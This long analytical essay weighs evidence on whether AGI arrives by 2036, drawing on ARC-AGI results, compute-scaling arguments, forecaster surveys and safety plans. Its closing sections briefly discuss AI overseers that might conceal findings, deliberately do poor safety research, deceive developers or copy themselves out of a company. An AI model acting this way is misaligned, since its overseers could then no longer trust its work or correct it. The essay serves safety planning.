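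Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026) that more of their current training won't enable language models to master a new field as a person does. The models learn largely by imitating what people have written, and their weights then stay fixed while people use them. To master a new field, a model would have to reproduce the effects of months of learning without changing its weights. Byrnes thinks this is far beyond what imitation can teach, however much text the model can hold in its working memory. He allows that engineers might write a separate program that keeps collecting new data and retraining the model, but the learning would then come from that program, and he takes no position on whether it would work.

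This exception matters because developers don't care which part of the system does the learning. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's staff know about unpublished research, but they also have reasons to sound confident.

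Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI mainly lacks an understanding of the physical world. He left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). At a lecture in Paris in September 2026, he said that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes his alternative, JEPA, which builds an internal representation of its surroundings and predicts how they will change, whereas a language model predicts the next word.

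LeCun supports this with a calculation, set out in Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words), or 60 terabytes at 3 bytes each. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the child's eyes have sent the brain roughly 100 terabytes at 2 megabytes per second. The child can't summarise a contract but knows that a cup pushed off a table will fall.

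The comparison is weaker than it looks because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so most of those terabytes are repetition. Children born blind also receive almost none of that data and still develop normal intelligence. Touching and moving things may matter more than seeing them, which would still support LeCun. But several definitions of AGI, including the one from Morris and colleagues, don't require physical work, and a system could run a software company despite understanding physical objects poorly.

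Gary Marcus, who objected to METR's use of a 50% success rate, has argued for decades that neural networks fail on cases unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. Most respondents to the AAAI survey also doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

Even if all these critics are right about what is missing, AGI could arrive before the end of 2036. Karpathy's ten-year estimate ends in October 2035. He called the problems tractable and said the figure came from intuition, after some 15 years of watching other people's predictions. According to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Karpathy called the agents of the day "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Better coding agents don't show that anyone has solved continual learning, but his quick reversal is a reason not to rely heavily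 on his date. Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), expects AGI "in the next decade or two", so he too gives the ten-year claim a fair chance.

Byrnes's argument in *Foom & Doom 1* only partly supports a late date. He expects superintelligence to come from a method more brain-like than language models, which a small group might develop suddenly and without enormous computing power. If he is right, we can infer very little from trends in language models about when AGI will arrive. It could come later than those trends suggest, or with less warning.

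*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses how new a method AGI would need. It dates neural networks to the 1950s, modern deep learning to 2010, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) to 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback to 2022, and step-by-step reasoning to 2024. Ten years may well be enough if AGI needs one more idea as important as the transformer, but the wait could be much longer if it needs something as different from deep learning as deep learning was from earlier AI. Nobody knows which is true, so the argument that today's AI lacks necessary abilities is a better reason to widen a forecast than to move it past 2036.

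The best evidence against the argument by 2030 would be an AI system that starts an unfamiliar job and needs steadily less help over six months, without its developer retraining it for that job. It should also learn from about as many examples as a person would need. LeCun could fairly ask for the same from a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. If systems by then still need as much correction in their sixth month as in their first, the argument will be considerably stronger.

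### The ARC-AGI tests

Sceptics can no longer rely on some of their favourite evidence. The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules from little experience. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, then applies the same rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%, which a 2025 forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, presented as part of the case against very near-term AGI.

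ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
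| GPT-6 | September 2 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 17 | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 95.8% | 100% |

Part of the jump in September probably comes from the more generous of ARC Prize's two setups, but GPT-6 Astra still scored 62.7% in the standard one, eight times GPT-5.6's score.

Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public. In the generous setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. It is now hard to argue that these systems can't learn new rules from little experience, at least in short games.

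Astra turned each game into compact symbolic rules, in a notation it made up as it went along. This suggests that symbols are useful, as Marcus has long argued, but also that a neural network can produce them without engineers building them in. François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark, made a narrower claim that the results don't refute. He said in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization", and Astra's gains may have come from later stages of training.

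The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Astra also relied on working memory, which Karpathy thought models already had, so its scores don't show that it would improve at a job over six months. Success on one test also carries over poorly to the next. As the table shows, GPT-5.6 had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 when it failed over 90% of ARC-AGI-3. A future benchmark may expose another large gap.

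The sceptical paper *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* described ARC-AGI-2 as a low bar that AI systems had some hope of clearing within a few years. A system that fails such a test is not AGI, though passing it proves little. But failure doesn't show how long the gap in ability will last. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in four months.

### Running short of money, chips and text

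Developers have made much of their progress by spending more, and spending can't keep growing at the same rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment grows 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a company that spent $10 billion this year would spend about $95 trillion in 2036, which is most of what the world now produces in a year. Chips and electricity may run short before money does, because factories and power stations take years to build.

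The supply of text for training AI models is also limited. According to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, and that developers could run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

Reinforcement learning let developers improve their models without more text, but Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that this was largely a one-off gain. He found from OpenAI's published charts that raising a model's score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80% took either about 100 times as much computing power per question or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning training. He estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times as much of this training.

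This was affordable only because developers started with so little of it. If pretraining uses one unit of computing power, the cost of each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning looks like this:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training | Increase over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

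Each row gives roughly the same improvement, but the first step adds almost nothing to the total cost, while the last multiplies it by nine. Ord thought in October 2025 that leading developers were close to the third row. After that, they would improve models mostly by letting them think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them. He expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, though he accepts that a new method could speed it up again.

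Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, one model needed 43 million tokens to score 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, a newer model needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. A task that costs $50,000 this year might therefore cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years. Epoch AI concedes that small, cheap models tend to look better on benchmarks than in real use. It also doubts Ord's figure of 10,000, because he took it from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and because better algorithms can make reinforcement learning much more efficient.

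Ord also asked whether longer time horizons simply reflect bigger budgets. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagreed after finding that time horizons still doubled about every three months when the AI could spend only 1/32 of what a person would cost. Bigger budgets therefore don't seem to explain most of the trend, although Ord could still be right that the training behind it will become too expensive.

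Growth in effective compute gives a measure of how much a slowdown would delay AGI. Suppose investment grows until the end of 2030 and then levels off, while hardware and algorithms improve at the rates Genewein and colleagues give. The ten years to the end of 2036 would then bring as much growth in effective compute as 7.7 years at the full rate. If algorithmic progress also slowed after 2030, from a 3-fold gain per year to 1.5-fold, because researchers had less computing power for experiments, the ten years would bring about 6 years' worth of growth.

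If time horizons grow in step with effective compute, they would still reach a month by 2036 despite the slowdown in inputs, on every trend with a doubling time of four or seven months. On the slowest trend, for reliable work at OpenAI, the date would slip from about 2041 to 2048 in the milder case and to the 2060s in the harsher one. Slowing inputs therefore push AGI past 2036 only if it is still far off when the slowdown begins. Someone who thinks reliable autonomy is improving slowly should take Ord's argument much more seriously than someone who expects AGI in 2029.

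People can test Ord's forecast soon. The best models have gained about 14 to 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If they are still improving at that rate in 2030, either growth in inputs hasn't slowed or progress depends on it less than he thinks.

### Capable AI that spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. The essay distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products, which is slower than either. In slides with the same title, Narayanan illustrates the stages with language models (the method), AI code editors (the product), individuals who make simple apps (early adoption) and highly personalised software (adaptation).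 Each stage has its own obstacles, and a better model removes only some of them.

Business software shows why the last stage, adoption, could be slow. Developers might eventually generate a program on the spot for a single team, but O'Reilly, a technology publisher, has published a prediction that this will take decades and has "little to do with the rate of AI capability improvement". Companies would have to change how they buy software, check it and decide who is responsible for it.

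Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Hospitals have good reason to test such tools for years before trusting them.

Patel calls slow adoption "cope", an excuse for missing capabilities. He borrows an argument from Byrnes that skilled immigrants join a new economy quickly because they can work out for themselves what it needs, and that AGI could do the same. This is persuasive for ordinary office work. But even a highly skilled foreign surgeon may wait years for permission to operate, and an AI surgeon would probably wait longer.

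AI companies are the clearest case of fast adoption. According to Wiblin, Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of its code, and OpenAI's researchers already use thousands of dollars' worth of agents a day. Staff at these companies understand the technology, they can usually reverse a mistake in code easily, and no regulator has to approve each new use. Few other employers have all these advantages, so it would be rash to expect hospitals, for example, to adopt AI as quickly. But AI can speed up its own development even if hospitals don't use it, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay autonomous AGI.

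Narayanan and Kapoor's view could support a later date for AGI if agents become reliable only by working in real hospitals and law firms, because organisations that keep agents out would also delay their improvement. If agents can become reliable without that experience, AGI could exist in 2032 while most people's jobs look much the same in 2040.

Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warns readers against adopting their view just because GPT-5 was disappointing. By the same reasoning, an impressive model like Astra doesn't refute it. Rapid adoption in places with strong reasons for caution would be better evidence against it. If hospitals, banks and courts in several countries were letting AI agents make serious decisions without human approval by 2030, within a year or two of the agents becoming capable of it, Narayanan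 and Kapoor would be wrong about the speed of change.

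## What do forecasters expect by 2036, and how good is their record?

Forecasters have the same trends and objections to consider, but their dates for AGI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to 2098. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions they answered.

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest survey of researchers four times since 2016. The latest round had a final sample of 1,580 people who had published at leading AI venues, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. AI Impacts collected their answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

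The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record across many subjects. Its latest dates for AGI, collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026, are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later. The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. It published its latest forecast on November 10 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

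Leaders of AI companies mostly give their forecasts in interviews and essays. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave one of the more precise ones in May 2026, The Decoder reported.

| Who | When asked | What exactly they forecast | Condition | Median date, or probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts survey, "all tasks" | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
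| AI Impacts survey, "all occupations" | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
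| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a maths exam and a video game | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | None | 66% of respondents think it exists or will within five years |
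| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | None stated | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher isn't in the table because it is a goal, and a company can set a goal that it expects to miss.

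### Two similar questions with dates 56 years apart

Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave 2042 as the date when machines could do every task, and 2098 as the date when they could do every occupation. These dates are inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, since some tasks aren't part of any occupation. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording contribute.

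AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asks in both questions when the machines would be feasible, not when anyone would adopt them. Cautious hospitals and slow regulators therefore shouldn't affect either date, which makes slow adoption a less likely explanation. But respondents may find it hard to ignore adoption when they picture a nurse or a judge instead of an abstract "task". The occupations question also had them think about particular jobs first, including one they expected to be among the last automated, which would bring the hardest cases to mind.

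Forecasts for the next ten years depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. In the 2023 round, respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 28% by 2036, and the earlier median in the 2024 round suggests closer to a third. But when the 2023 respondents were asked about automating all occupations, they didn't give even a 10% chance until 2037. Someone could therefore use the same survey to argue that AGI by 2036 is a serious possibility or that it is rather unlikely.

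The dates also depend on how the question is asked and how analysts process the answers. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and asks others for the chance that it will be reached within set numbers of years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that different framings produce substantially different results. If a respondent gives only a 30% chance within the longest period, analysts estimate the year for 50% by fitting a curve to the answers, so a date as distant as 2098 may depend heavily on the shape of the curve.

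They must then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three people give AGI a 90%, a 20% and a 10% chance by 2036. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%, and either would be a fair summary.

### Conditions and definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the chance by 2050 is roughly 40%. If between a quarter and a third of the conditional probability falls before the end of 2036, the chance by then is 20–27%. (The shares are assumptions, and multiplying medians from a group is only approximate.)

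The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which may differ from what is true. The institute ran into this problem with another question, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. It had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had best matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute originally reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, but an expert who was certain of moderate progress could still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute changed the wording after readers objected.

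Metaculus's tests, by contrast, are definite enough to settle a bet, but they cover only a small part of what most people mean by AGI. A system could pass every test, including the maths exam and the video game, without being able to run a project for a month. The Metaculus dates of 2028 and 2032 are therefore weak evidence about when autonomous systems will arrive.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast applies only if nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. That condition matters more than it did a year ago, because Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Indian Express. If the companies do slow down, AGI could arrive years later than predicted, and the delay wouldn't show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

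### Who answers

AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% responded. It thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey recruited from. This could make the survey's dates too late if insiders know something others don't, or more sensible if insiders' enthusiasm for their own work biases their forecasts.

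For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than those at companies that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. This is some evidence that the two groups think differently, but the sample is too small to measure the difference reliably.

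The Cybernews poll gives much earlier dates than AI Impacts, though both asked researchers. About 22% of its respondents thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five years. The poll's definition requires AI to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is far easier than beating everyone at everything. The poll also took place nearly two years later, after GPT-6 Astra came out. But 52% of respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so some must either expect that breakthrough soon or use "AGI" differently in different answers.

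Experts haven't always expected advanced AI sooner than the public. In a 2018 survey, Americans gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. Experts at the time put it decades later. The positions now seem to have reversed. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts. The comparison is rough because the questions differ.

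### What changed after METR's report

Several forecasters changed their forecast dates within days of METR's November 5 report that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Ajeya Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the finding implied much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Her "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year.

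Lifland and colleagues all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They reached similar dates in several ways:

- Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its ability to pick promising ideas, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the growth in how much of its research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
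- Extending the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028.

The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks because they rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's staff may overrate how much AI helps them.

Lifland and colleagues also used their main model, which simulates many possible futures. They kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, the figure they derived from METR's report. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. But even in the most aggressive version of the model, such a large speed-up had less than a 4% chance. A result that unlikely suggests the model itself may be wrong, and if so, the matching simulations are a poor guide to what comes next. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

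In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz was more cautious, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought many people were belatedly reacting to things Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

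News coverage can easily make such forecasts sound more definite than they are. According to the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That is the early end of a range, so a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2035 could still agree with it.

These forecasters also read and talk to each other, so several revisions in one week aren't independent evidence. One commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a forum post about planning under uncertain dates, tries to limit this by stating probabilities close to their own view, without fully adjusting for what others think. Their median would be later if they did.

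The large surveys and panels don't yet reflect METR's report. AI Impacts' respondents answered before GPT-5 existed, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered six months before the report. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2042 therefore comes from people answering at different times.

### Sixty years of predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they were still far from able to do so.

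Such errors may follow a pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that past forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were asked. The data were limited, but the finding is a good reason to be suspicious of any forecast of AGI in about twenty years.

AI Impacts' surveys don't fit the pattern well. When asked in 2016 when AI would be able to do all tasks, respondents said 2061. The answer was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. But 18 years is within Armstrong and Sotala's range. If respondents in 2032 again expect AGI to be 18 years away, the old pattern will look much more plausible.

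All three revisions moved the date earlier. If forecasters had taken proper account of the evidence, later revisions shouldn't usually go in a predictable direction. Three earlier dates in a row could easily be chance, but they might mean that researchers react too slowly to new evidence, in which case the 2042 forecast is also too late.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, says that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028 by publication, while other authors had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They kept 2027 partly because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, though many readers took the title as the group's prediction. The post suggests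 treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning there is about an 80% chance that actual progress will be slower.

In February 2026, *AI 2027*'s authors graded its predictions for 2025. Measured progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that rate, the 32 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would become about 49, and the scenario's final events would arrive in mid-2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The two assessments use different measures, so both could be right. Naam would dispute the second, because he thinks data on real work at OpenAI and Google show AI well behind the scenario.

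Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have changed their forecasts a lot. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 in February and the end of 2029 by August. Lifland's was 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 by November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

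The dates then started moving earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the required 80% time horizon for a coding agent from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

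In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat greater confidence. Less than three months later, METR's report suggested that AI was speeding up research far more than the model predicted. The same kind of assumption about AI's effect on research speed had pushed the dates back in December. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027.

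Nikola Jurkovic also moved an AGI estimate later and then back again. In late 2024, Jurkovic expected AGI, defined as AI that could do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, by about the end of 2027. In February 2026, after some predictions for 2025 had slightly overestimated progress, Jurkovic moved the median to the end of 2029, then returned it to the end of 2027 after METR's report. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development.

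Forecasters should respond to new evidence, so these changes aren't failures in themselves. But a median that can move by two years in nine months is much less precise than the date makes it sound. None of Jurkovic's or Kokotajlo's medians passed the end of 2036, the cutoff that matters for the ten-year claim. Lifland's reached 2035, which implied only slightly better than even odds of arrival by that cutoff.

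### Forecasts of benchmarks

People can check forecasts of benchmark scores within a year or two, which makes them the best available test of a forecaster's skill. The results are mixed. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* predicted higher scores for 2025 than AI systems achieved, though its writer didn't think this should change the views of forecasters as a whole by much.

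Specialists have also underestimated how much AI would help with research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup.

Forecasters who predict benchmark scores accurately don't necessarily predict the arrival of AGI accurately. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But two people could predict the same scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive if only one of them thought the benchmarks measured progress towards it. Epoch AI describes this disagreement about benchmarks as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company with longer timelines.

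### How much weight can a ten-year claim bear?

Forecasts give good support to the claim that AGI could well exist by the end of 2036. The groups that expect AGI later imply a probability of roughly 20% to 35% for demanding definitions, and even the question about all occupations gets close to 10%. The groups that expect it sooner imply well over 50%.

The claim that AGI will *probably* exist by 2036 is harder to defend from forecasts alone. It depends on choosing a definition of AGI that doesn't require physical work, and on trusting people who follow AI closely over a broader range of researchers. There are reasons to do both. The definition fits what OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build, and the broad surveys are old and have so far been moving towards the earlier dates. But the people with the earliest dates have just made large revisions because of one report, and most of its key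 evidence is secret. A probability between 30% and 80% seems defensible for AI that can do nearly all remote work by 2036.

The forecasting record doesn't justify near certainty that AGI will or won't arrive by 2036. Simon was an expert and still got the date wrong, and today's experts have no record of predicting AGI correctly because no prediction of its arrival can be confirmed until it happens. Company leaders' statements are often too vague to score. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, a prediction consistent with its arrival in either 2026 or 2046.

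## How does the expected date change plans for oversight?

If AGI by 2036 is plausible but not certain, people planning its oversight have to choose between safeguards that would be ready soon and ones that might work better but would take many years. A mathematical proof that a system will stay within its limits would be more useful than a set of imperfect checks, but not if the proof came ten years after the system.

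### Google DeepMind's assumptions

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain how Google DeepMind chooses which safeguards to work on. They find it plausible that powerful AI (Exceptional AGI on the scale from Morris and colleagues) will exist by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that a developer could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary. These safeguards need to fit the way companies already train and run models. They leave out slower research, such as formal methods (mathematical proofs about software), though they think it also deserves investment.

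The plan rests on four assumptions besides the uncertain date. One is that developers will keep using present methods, which combine learning and search with huge amounts of data and computing power. If these methods stop improving, much of the safety research will lose its relevance, but much of the danger will also go away. If a new method replaces them, many of the safeguards may not work with it, and Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach. If that happens suddenly, as Steven Byrnes thinks it might, Google DeepMind could have safeguards ready by 2030 that don't suit the new systems.

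Shah and colleagues also assume that AI won't stop improving when it reaches the level of the best people. The best chess program's rating implies that it would win 98.8% of the time against the strongest human player in history. Spectators often can't tell whether such a program's strange move is brilliant or a blunder, and people may have the same trouble judging an AI system's research. The plan therefore relies on AI to help people oversee AI, for example by having one system point out flaws in another's work to a human judge. They expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety.

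Under this plan, the system that does the checking may itself be misaligned and fail to report what it finds. It could also deliberately do slightly bad safety research, which would be hard to notice because nobody knows in advance what good research would have found. An early date makes both problems worse because people would have fewer years to learn when they can trust these systems before having to depend on them.

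Another assumption is that automated research could make progress much faster, leaving people very little time to react. In the simple feedback model, progress speeds up if *r*, the return to research, is above 1. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. The median estimates for several other kinds of software are above 1, but the differences are not statistically significant. These estimates don't settle whether runaway acceleration is possible, but a smaller acceleration would also disrupt plans. If progress becomes twice as fast, as METR thinks it roughly has at Anthropic, a team that expected three years to prepare for a capability gets 18 months.

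Finally, they assume that general capabilities won't jump far beyond the level expected from growth in computing power and research effort. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, because automated researchers would add so much effort. Even then, developers could test their safeguards on each generation of models and postpone work on problems that seem several generations away, such as superintelligence.

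One of the postponed problems is "goal drift", in which a system learns so much while it works that its goals change and its safety training no longer holds. Shah and colleagues postponed work on it partly because AI was poor at picking up new skills on the spot, a weakness that the ARC-AGI tests measure. Seventeen months later, GPT-6 Astra did well on the third of those tests, which involves learning short games. Shah and colleagues had asked researchers to keep watching this ability so that they would notice when the risk became more plausible. Astra's scores are a reason to reconsider goal drift, although learning a short game is very different from changing one's goals.

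### What an early date favours

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considered an even tighter deadline. Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, imagined an AI company that fully expects to build AGI by 2027 and will carry out any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. He thought this date was plausible enough, at more than 10%, that somebody should have a plan for it. He set two minimum goals:

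- By the time AI can replace a top researcher, nobody can steal the model and it can't copy itself out of the company.
- The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research isn't successfully deceiving its developers.

This AI would then do most of the remaining work. Hobbhahn imagines it doing 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year, so his plan depends on AI systems that can be trusted to do research at least as much as Google DeepMind's plan does.

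To get that far, he wants companies to keep their models' reasoning human-readable, monitor the models closely, limit the damage a deceptive one could do, and learn why models deceive. He thinks companies should accept double the cost for ordinary uses, and up to five times the cost for high-stakes ones, if this makes the reasoning easier to understand. He admits that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might not pay that much. He calls his plan a bare minimum, like fitting a car with brakes before considering seat belts or airbags.

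In his median scenario, AI would reliably complete eight-hour machine-learning tasks in 2026. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, so AI's reliability seems to be behind his schedule. METR's report on Anthropic is a reason not to dismiss the schedule altogether.

Hobbhahn assumes there will be no major treaties and no big new laws in the United States or Britain before AGI, which leaves almost everything to company practice. That assumption may be realistic for a two-year plan, but the plan leaves out work that would help governments act sooner. A government with only a few months might have to use emergency powers, for example to send in inspectors or order a company to stop training a model. It can use these powers much faster than it can pass a law, but only if the legal authority already exists and someone in government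 understands AI well enough to know when to use it.

### What a late date favours

Projects that take years to produce results become much more attractive if AGI is further away. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord's examples are founding a research field, completing a PhD, training students and rising through a large organisation or government. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) mentions supporting junior politicians, who might hold higher office by 2035, and building a community of AI safety researchers in China. Treaties and new inspection bodies also suit a later date, because countries must first agree on what to forbid and how to check that everyone complies.

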